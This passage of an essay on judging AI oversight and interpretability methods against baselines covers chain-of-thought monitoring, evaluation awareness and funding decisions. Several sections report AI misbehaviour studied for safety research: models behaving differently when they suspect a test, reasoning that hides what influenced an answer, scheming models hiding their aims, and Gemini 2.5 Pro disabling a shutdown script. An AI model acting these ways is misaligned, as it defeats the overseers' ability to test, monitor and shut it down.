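The third premise is the doubtful one. Debate has helped judges who lacked a document much more than judges who couldn't follow the reasoning, so it seems to require judges to have some of the ability it is meant to replace. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no human judgements of the hard task. Each method had to extract a language model's own view of whether a statement was true. Some used no labels and searched the activations for a direction along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question got opposite scores. Another trained a linear probe on easy comparisons of numbers, in the hope that it would carry over to harder material.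 The researchers had the correct labels but used them only for scoring and for reference methods.

These methods can do well on school mathematics problems under ideal conditions. The researchers then made the data more like what an overseer would face. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, although the question in the prompt was about truth. On sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, the unsupervised methods did poorly even with a balanced training set, and often did worse when malicious examples were rare or absent. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinion, one method marked every liberal opinion as correct. Combining methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all the challenges.

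Some of the datasets were artificial, and the study left out methods that retrain the whole model. Still, it directly tests what happens when the condition is missing, and methods built for that situation mostly failed. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because an overseer without labels has nothing to check the method against.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

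Evidence has grown within a year that this condition is ceasing to hold. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described most leading reasoning models as fairly easy to monitor and reported no meaningful loss from reinforcement learning at the scales then in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details how Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. Even when nobody gave Astra a reason to hide anything, it tended to write shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the difference disappeared when both models wrote equally long reasoning. It remained in a few tests because something the researchers had added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, while its reasoning justified them as if Astra had reached them independently.

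Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The card refers to tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks Astra can manage this way may be about ten times longer than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought have become more important, and the company is looking into activation monitoring. But a simple alternative, monitoring only actions and final answers, worked better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra's answers more often cited what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything generally scored lower.

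Written reasoning doesn't always matter less in larger models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 small open models on a puzzle that required tracking four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the model carried on from the mistake. The smallest Qwen3 models did so in 16–18% of cases and those with 14 billion parameters in 97–100%, which shows that the larger models were using what they had written. Without writing, even the larger models could only guess when a puzzle had four or more swaps.

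The same study includes a small example where the condition no longer holds. On puzzles with just two swaps, the smallest chatbot version of Qwen3 got 9% right without writing out its reasoning, while the largest got 58%. A model can therefore depend more on written reasoning for hard tasks while needing it for fewer tasks overall. Whether the second premise holds for a particular danger depends on whether the dangerous task is still hard for the model.

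Needing to write doesn't guarantee that a model will write down what matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on tasks that included a difficult medical diagnosis. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model would give the target answer less than 1% of the time without it. To find how often a fact about the patient had influenced the answer, they compared how often the model was right with the fact in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀):

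minimum share of correct answers influenced = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. On the diagnosis task, this minimum share was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical detail, and the models almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues suggest how this can happen. A model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then silently account for the patient's age in a single step. They expect monitoring to work when the thing being monitored itself takes a long series of steps. If they are right, overseers would become unable to detect subtle biases well before they became unable to detect elaborate plans. The result also helps supporters of new methods, because the condition already fails on some tasks and they can test a replacement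 on those tasks now.

One contributor to an AI safety forum makes this case for activation oracles, describing them as chain-of-thought monitoring for activations. The contributor argues that as models grow, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks, but any general reasoning they do internally should have a structure that another network can learn to read. The contributor accepts that simple black-box methods mostly beat oracles in audits. The remaining reason to favour oracles is that a scheming model, one that hides its real aims from its overseers, would probably find them harder to defeat on purpose. The contributor calls this a conceptual argument and wants stress tests to check it, but warns that a fair contest is hard to define.

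The forum argument doesn't resolve a problem with applying the third premise to oracles. An oracle that answers by reconstructing nearby text depends on that text almost as much as a chain-of-thought monitor does. If the model stopped writing down the reasoning that matters, that oracle would lose its evidence too.

### Removing a known cue without labelled examples

Linear probes need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, and sometimes nobody can supply the right ones. Marks imagines a pneumonia classifier trained on positive X-rays from one hospital and negative X-rays from another. It can score perfectly by recognising the hospital. Better data would fix this, but collecting it might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

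Marks's essay *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* describes an experiment that reproduced the problem on a small scale. The researchers trained a classifier built on a small language model, Pythia-70M, on professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On balanced test data, its output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. The researchers used SAEs to find the 67 features that contributed most to its answers, and judged from sample texts that 55 of them concerned gender. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Then retraining the last step on the same biased data raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers made the correction without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

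The experiment seemed to satisfy all three premises, but simply deleting gendered words worked about as well. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, this gave 93.7% on an early layer of the same model, though only 86.5% on the layer Marks had used. The SAE method was also fairly close to deleting words. Switching off just ten features that respond to individual tokens gave 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55 before retraining.

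Word deletion doesn't need labelled examples of male nurses either, so the first premise was false for this task. The missing data made one baseline fail, but not the best one. A supporter has to show that every reasonable baseline depends on the condition, which is much harder than showing that the usual one does. Deletion does require somebody to know the cue in advance, while inspecting features might reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. But Marks wasn't sure that interpretability was useful for discovering such cues.

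He also identified a case in which the third premise would probably fail. Suppose one classifier tracks what is true and another tracks what intelligent people believe to be true, and the two agree on every example that people can check. Marks expected researchers to be able to find the features behind each classifier's answers, but to fail completely at telling a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". People interpret features by looking at texts that activate them, so they can't tell these two apart if they can't judge whether the texts are true.

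### A safety test that stopped working

Tests of a model's behaviour also depend on the model acting as it would in real use. This became noticeably harder to assume with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. One test put the model in 100 invented situations that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model did nothing misaligned in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

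To find out whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were SAE features. They computed each of the other four by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then suppressed each direction while the model responded. In every case the model mentioned being tested less often, and for some directions it began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of situations. For most directions the rate of misbehaviour was 1–5% or zero. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause it.

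The 8% figure is roughly the highest rate of misbehaviour from any of the directions, on one test, at a strength the researchers had tuned to produce a large effect. People sometimes cite it as the model's true rate of misbehaviour, which the experiment can't establish. On a second test, about research sabotage, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, and on a third, about financial crime, it stayed at zero. Without any suppression, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the situations in the first test and over 40% in the second. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, and that the model had also improved.

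The case is good evidence that a condition the baseline depends on can hold for one model and fail for the next, and that a white-box method can then provide information that the original test doesn't. It is weaker evidence for SAEs. In a separate set of simulated conversations, one SAE feature and one of the simple subtractions each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, so the simpler technique also worked. Anthropic also didn't compare suppression with a more realistic version of the test, which might have revealed the same tendency without access to activations.

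Later models had the same problem. In a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it left the full results of an older set of tests out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three kinds of scenario. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore thought that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence in either direction.

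### Sandwiching and planted flaws

Researchers can't test methods on future models, but they can build situations that resemble the future in one respect. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, people without expertise supervise a model on a task they can't judge well, and experts who take no part in the supervision check the result. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple form of sandwiching in 2022. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer difficult exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did better with the chatbot than either they or the chatbot did alone.

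Sandwiching removes the first condition for the supervisor and keeps it for the experimenter. Suppose non-experts get 60 of 100 questions right alone and experts get 90. A method that raises the non-experts to 75 has closed half the gap. But if the model gets 75 right by itself, the non-experts could have done as well by accepting all its answers, so the method has added nothing.

A good result shows that people can supervise work beyond their own knowledge when somebody else has that knowledge, but not whether they could if no expert existed. The model has probably also learned from what experts wrote, and in the usual version it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

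The other stand-in is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden flaw. In the auditing game that Marks helped design, the model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The habits were connected by its belief that the network that scored its answers during training favored them, and it had learned never to admit this belief. Because the designers knew about the belief, they could tell whether an investigator had found the connection or only a list of habits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Such models could address the main weakness of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, since researchers would know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

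Planted flaws let researchers count how many flaws a method misses, and clean copies of the model let them count false alarms. But researchers can't tell from planted flaws whether a flaw that arises by accident would look the same inside the model. Narrow training can leave clear traces in activations, which favours white-box methods. Today's models may be worse at keeping secrets than future ones, which favours simply questioning the model. Tests with planted flaws can therefore overrate either approach, and in *AuditBench* the ranking of tools changed with how researchers had trained the flawed models.

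A successful white-box method may still need behavioural evidence to confirm its findings. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will persuade people only if it rests at least partly on what the model does. Malign reasoning decoded from activations could be enough if it also predicted the model's actions. A new method can thus raise an alarm without visible misbehaviour, but its developers need some visible misbehaviour to show that its alarms are meaningful.

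### Refuting a claim about the future

One objection is that the three-premise argument can protect any method from refutation. If a method loses in 2026, its supporters can say that models are not yet capable enough for its advantage to appear. If it loses again in 2028, they can say the same thing. Nobody can test an advantage that always lies in the future, and supporters of a useless method could claim one as easily as supporters of a good method.

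Supporters can answer by building a test today where the condition is missing. They need to confirm by measurement that it is missing, as Bürger and colleagues did when they required the model to fail without written reasoning. They should then run the strongest baseline they can find and check that it does badly. If it still does well, the first premise is wrong for that task, as it was for the biographies. If both methods do badly, the earlier loss may still be uninformative, but the supporters have no evidence that their method will work when the baseline doesn't. Removing the condition gradually is better still. Canavan and colleagues trained on command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and supporters of a new method could use a series like this to predict where the ranking will change.

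Some conditions are very hard to remove. Marks describes a model that behaves perfectly until it is certain that nobody is testing it, so no input researchers can write will make it behave differently from a trustworthy model. The nearest substitute is a model with a planted flaw. Without a test on such a model, the argument applies equally to every method that reads a model's internals, so it gives no reason to prefer an oracle to an SAE or a linear probe.

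Researchers could run such a test on activation oracles now. On the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced many answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned it, so a chain-of-thought monitor would miss it. Researchers could ask an oracle which facts about the patient had affected the diagnosis and compare its answers with the measured influences. The strongest baseline would be the procedure Bürger and colleagues used, which was to change one fact in the prompt and see whether the diagnoses changed. It needs no access to activations and would be hard to beat when there are only a dozen known facts to vary. An oracle would have a better chance if there were too many possible influences to vary one by one, or if nobody had thought of the one that mattered.

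## Deciding how much research a losing method deserves

A funder who accepts that a new method lost for uninformative reasons still has to decide how much more research to pay for. Philosophers of science have debated similar decisions since at least the 1970s, and simple arithmetic can help with some of these decisions.

### Laudan on the rate of progress

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan separated accepting a theory from pursuing it (summarised in Moser 1991, *Scientific Rationality and Progress*). He judged theories by the number and importance of the problems they solve, minus the problems that count against them, and applied this to research traditions, which are families of theories with shared basic assumptions. In his view, scientists should accept the tradition that currently solves problems best, but it is always rational to pursue one that is improving faster than its rivals.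 In the opening case, this means using the simple classifier and continuing to research the new detector, which is improving faster.

Laudan also thought that an unsolved problem counts against a theory only if a rival has solved it. The same logic applies to comparisons with baselines. SAEs' trouble detecting harmful intent counts against them because linear probes detect it well. SAEs also can't expose a model that never misbehaves in tests, but nobody holds that against SAEs in particular.

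Moser's main objection is that Laudan's account is circular. Laudan defined rationality in terms of progress and progress in terms of adequate solutions, but scientists need standards of rationality to decide which solutions are adequate. SAEs had a practical version of this problem, because they improved quickly at reconstructing activations before anyone had shown that this made them useful. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) also criticises Laudan's rule, using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing as its main case.

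For a funder, the rule also leaves out how much the research would cost and how far the method is behind the baseline. A method that goes from solving one problem to three has tripled its score but may still be decades behind a baseline that solves 80.

### Lakatos on programmes that are failing

Imre Lakatos judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by its predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the theories in a programme share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change one of the assumptions around it. Lakatos allowed this as long as the programme was progressive, meaning that new versions predicted surprising facts and some of those predictions came true. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return about 76 years later,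 and it did. In a degenerating programme, researchers predict nothing new, or their new predictions keep failing.

The core claim behind SAEs is roughly that each activation combines a few meaningful features. When SAEs lost to linear probes, the DeepMind team kept that claim and changed the SAEs' training text, which Lakatos would have allowed. But the change closed only half the gap, and the team's main prediction, that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data, had already failed. To show that the programme is progressive, a supporter needs a successful prediction that users of probes would not have made.

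Lakatos thought critics should be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to produce a successful prediction. He also insisted that degenerating programmes sometimes recover, so no verdict on them is final. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that such standards have little practical force without a time limit, because anyone allowed to wait for a recovery can always wait a little longer. Lakatos's test is useful for assessing how a programme is doing now, but a funder has to decide how long to wait for it to improve.

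### Kitcher on dividing the work

A choice that is sensible for each researcher can be bad for the field. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all use X-ray images because they agree that X-rays give each of them a better chance than guessing with models. They never find the structure, and some of them should have tried models instead.

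In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance with unlimited researchers, and k measures how quickly extra researchers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. If there are N researchers, the number who should use the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

Suppose the better method has p₁ = 0.6, the worse one has p₂ = 0.2, k is 0.05 and there are 100 researchers. If all 100 use the better method, their chance of success is about 60%. The formula assigns 61 to the better method and 39 to the worse one, which raises the chance to 74%. Moving those 39 people lowers the better method's chance of success by only about two percentage points, because it still has plenty of researchers, and adds 17 points through the worse method.

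The argument is weaker in a small field. With the same figures but only 21 researchers, all of them should use the better method. The argument can also fail if a method needs a minimum number of people before it makes much progress, because splitting the field may leave both methods with too few. And Kitcher assumes that everyone will recognise a correct answer, which is often untrue of safety problems.

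Kitcher also found Laudan's distinction insufficient by itself. A scientist who only wants to reach the truth personally should work on whatever is most likely to lead there, but working on the weaker idea makes sense for someone who wants the whole community to succeed. One of his examples is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift, which was later accepted, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out. Another is Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning, which was wrong. Kitcher thinks giving phlogiston every chance did chemistry no harm.

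In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) similarly found that a mix of mavericks and followers is ideal in many research domains, partly because the mavericks make the followers more productive. But researchers may not divide their effort well without help. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions also affect how a community divides its effort.

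Kitcher's model supports having somebody work on SAEs, but not necessarily any particular laboratory. Google DeepMind's decision to give SAEs a lower priority is consistent with the model, since the team thought SAEs were useful but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

### Nanda and Gao on what counts as progress

Neel Nanda's team and Leo Gao disagree about how to measure progress in interpretability. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those fail.

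The team followed this advice when investigating why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need white-box methods. The same fix did not always work on some OpenAI coding models, so the explanation may not cover every model.

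Nanda's team also wants ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to be validated on tasks. It regrets judging SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and says it learned little in the first six months about how promising SAEs were. For exploratory work, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows early signs of working.

Gao responded the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on very different future systems.

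Gao also describes ways to measure progress. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict the feature's activations, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check whether the model still performs as well. To test a circuit, they can replace activations in ways that should make no difference if their account of the circuit is correct. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

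There has been progress by those weaker measures. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but only in weight-sparse models trained for the purpose.

One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. If Gao would settle for explanations that are more reliable than those from other methods, the reader saw little difference between his goal and the pragmatic one. The reader still wanted researchers to pursue most of the projects Gao listed.

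Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will eliminate research that produces understanding before it produces results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work that black-box researchers avoid, yet must beat them on the same metric, so over time only work that improves the metric survives. Potts gives examples of understanding that improved performance. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of explaining an image network's outputs to find a better ImageNet classifier, and later discoveries about the internals of vision transformers led to improvements in them. These are selected successes, but they show that research aimed at understanding can eventually pass a practical test.

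Both approaches risk improving a score that no longer reflects the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look for such gaps regularly, but doesn't say how often. One safeguard would be a second, more realistic task that nobody uses for tuning. If scores on the first task keep rising while those on the second stay flat, the first is probably no longer a good substitute for the real goal. Gao's measures need the same check, because Drori found a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense rule that the model had no reason to have learned.

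Nanda has the better case on deciding what to use and what to fund next, because if every method scores zero, a funder can't tell which ones need more time and which will never work. Gao has a good case for keeping some long-term work that wouldn't score well on any current task. Nanda's team accepts this, calling ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. They still disagree, mostly about where the next researcher should go. In Kitcher's model, that depends on how many people already work on each approach, and Nanda's team admits it finds this hard to judge.

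### Paying for a trial first

A funder can often pay for a small trial before committing to the whole project. Suppose fully developing a new method would cost 8, success would be worth 100, and the chance of success is 5%. Funding it outright has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 8, or −3.

Now suppose a trial costs 1 and gives a positive result for 80% of methods that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. Only 4 of those 23 percentage points come from methods that would succeed, so a positive result raises the chance of success to 4/23, or about 17%. Full development is then worth 17.4 − 8, or 9.4. The funder always pays for the trial but goes on to full development only 23% of the time, so the plan is worth 0.23 × 9.4 − 1, or about 1.2, which makes the project a modestly good investment instead of a bad one.

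The value of the trial depends on the initial chance of success.

| Initial chance of success | Value of funding outright | Chance after a positive trial | Value of running the trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −5 | 11% | −0.3 |
| 5% | −3 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 31% | 4.9 |
| 20% | 12 | 50% | 12.4 |
| 30% | 22 | 63% | 20.0 |

With these costs, the funder should drop the method if its initial chance is below about 3.5% and proceed without the trial if it is above about 22%. Between those figures, the trial is the best choice. A loss to a baseline can therefore lower a method's chances considerably and still leave a trial worth funding.

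The trial also has to be accurate. If it gave a positive result for 40% of bad methods instead of 20%, the plan would lose 0.4 at an initial chance of 5%. If it also detected only 60% of good methods, a positive result would raise the chance of success to just 7%. Full development breaks even only if that chance is at least 8%, so the funder would reject the method whatever the result, and the money spent on the trial would be wasted. A cheap test on a task with little connection to the real goal could easily be this uninformative.

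A trial can also miss too many good methods. If only half of them passed and 20% of the bad ones still did, the plan would lose 0.2. This could happen if good methods often perform poorly at the trial's scale.

### Slow starters

Engineers choosing among many designs often use successive halving. They test every design on a small budget, drop the worse half, double the budget for each remaining design, and repeat until one is left. Suppose a laboratory has 64 detectors and starts by training each on 1,000 labelled requests. In the sixth and last round, it trains the remaining two on 32,000 requests each and picks the better one. The six rounds process 384,000 training examples in total, while training all 64 detectors on 32,000 requests each would process about two million.

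The new detector from the opening case needs about 31,000 labelled requests to overtake the simple classifier, which it would reach just before the last round. Successive halving would almost certainly eliminate it earlier. With 1,000 requests, the detector makes 24 errors per 100 and the simple classifier makes 10, so the laboratory would drop the detector in the first round if most of its rivals resemble the classifier. Successive halving compares scores at the current budget, so it works well when early rankings last and badly when the curves cross later. A variant called Hyperband reduces this risk by running the procedure several times, sometimes with fewer candidates and a larger first budget. This gives methods that improve late a better chance but uses more resources.

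Mathematicians study a related choice in "rising bandit" problems. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards stay the same, so a long run of poor results is a good reason to give up on an option. In a rising bandit problem, an option's reward grows the more the player uses it, much as a method may improve with research, so the player has to consider how much better each option could become.

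A laboratory can't put an upper limit on how much a losing method will improve without some assumption about growth. A common one is diminishing returns, which means each gain is no larger than the one before. Suppose a new method solves 20 of 100 test cases after one month of research, 28 after two and 33 after three. The last monthly gain was five, so under diminishing returns the method can solve at most 33 + 6 × 5, or 63, after six more months. If the baseline solves 70 and the laboratory needs a replacement within those six months, it can drop the new method now.

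With twelve more months, the limit would be 93, and dropping the method would be premature. But if the method gained only three in the fourth month, reaching 36, the limit for the remaining 11 months would be 69, and the laboratory could stop. This approach gives slow starters more of a chance than successive halving does, because it drops a method only when even an optimistic forecast falls short. Measurement errors still matter because an error of one case in the monthly gain changes a twelve-month forecast by 12 cases.

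The assumption of diminishing returns may also be wrong. A method that needs a critical mass of researchers or data, as in Kitcher's other version of his model, can improve slowly for a long time and then quickly. Early scores can't rule this out, so supporters who expect a late jump should explain what will cause it and how much research it will take. Otherwise, the funder has no more reason to expect a jump from their method than from any other.

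### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

After a disappointing result, supporters can nearly always find a fault that the next version might fix, and sometimes they are right. It is easier to agree on what would count as failure before anyone has seen the result. For the new detector in the opening case, the laboratory could write down four things:

- **Predicted slope:** errors halve with each tenfold increase in labelled requests.
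- **Next test:** 100,000 labelled requests, where the new detector should make about 6 errors per 100 and the simple classifier about 8.
- **Deadline:** the end of 2028, by which time the laboratory expects to have 300,000 labelled requests.
- **Result that ends the work:** 9 or more errors per 100 in the next test.

The limit of 9 errors per 100 comes from the deadline. On its present trend, the classifier will make about 7.7 errors per 100 with 300,000 requests. If the new detector falls from 12 errors to 9 in the next test and keeps improving at that rate, it will make about 7.8 and narrowly lose. A result of 8 in the next test would miss the prediction but leave the detector on course to win in time. The laboratory should measure the errors on at least 10,000 fresh requests, so that chance rarely shifts the result by more than about 0.6 errors per 100. If somebody finds a better way to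 train the classifier in the meantime, the laboratory should lower the limit.

Research teams and funders with different deadlines can reasonably make different decisions about the same method. Nanda's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that will be useful within two to five, because it thinks very capable AI may arrive that soon. The team would have little reason to pursue a method that will probably take 15 years to beat its baseline, but a funder who expects slower progress in AI might support it.

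Long-term research can have a stopping rule too, even if it has no practical task yet. Gao hopes researchers can eventually produce an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. A funder could ask his team to choose one of the strict tests on which every method now scores zero, and say what score it expects on a small model by a certain date. If the score were still zero on that date, the funder would have a reason to move the money elsewhere, but the team would not have to beat a linear probe to keep its funding.

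Someone outside the project should check the result against the rule, and any extension should have its own deadline. The laboratory can also record what would make it reconsider, such as labelling requests becoming much cheaper. If it drops the detector in 2027, another team could then resume the work if the facts behind the decision changed.
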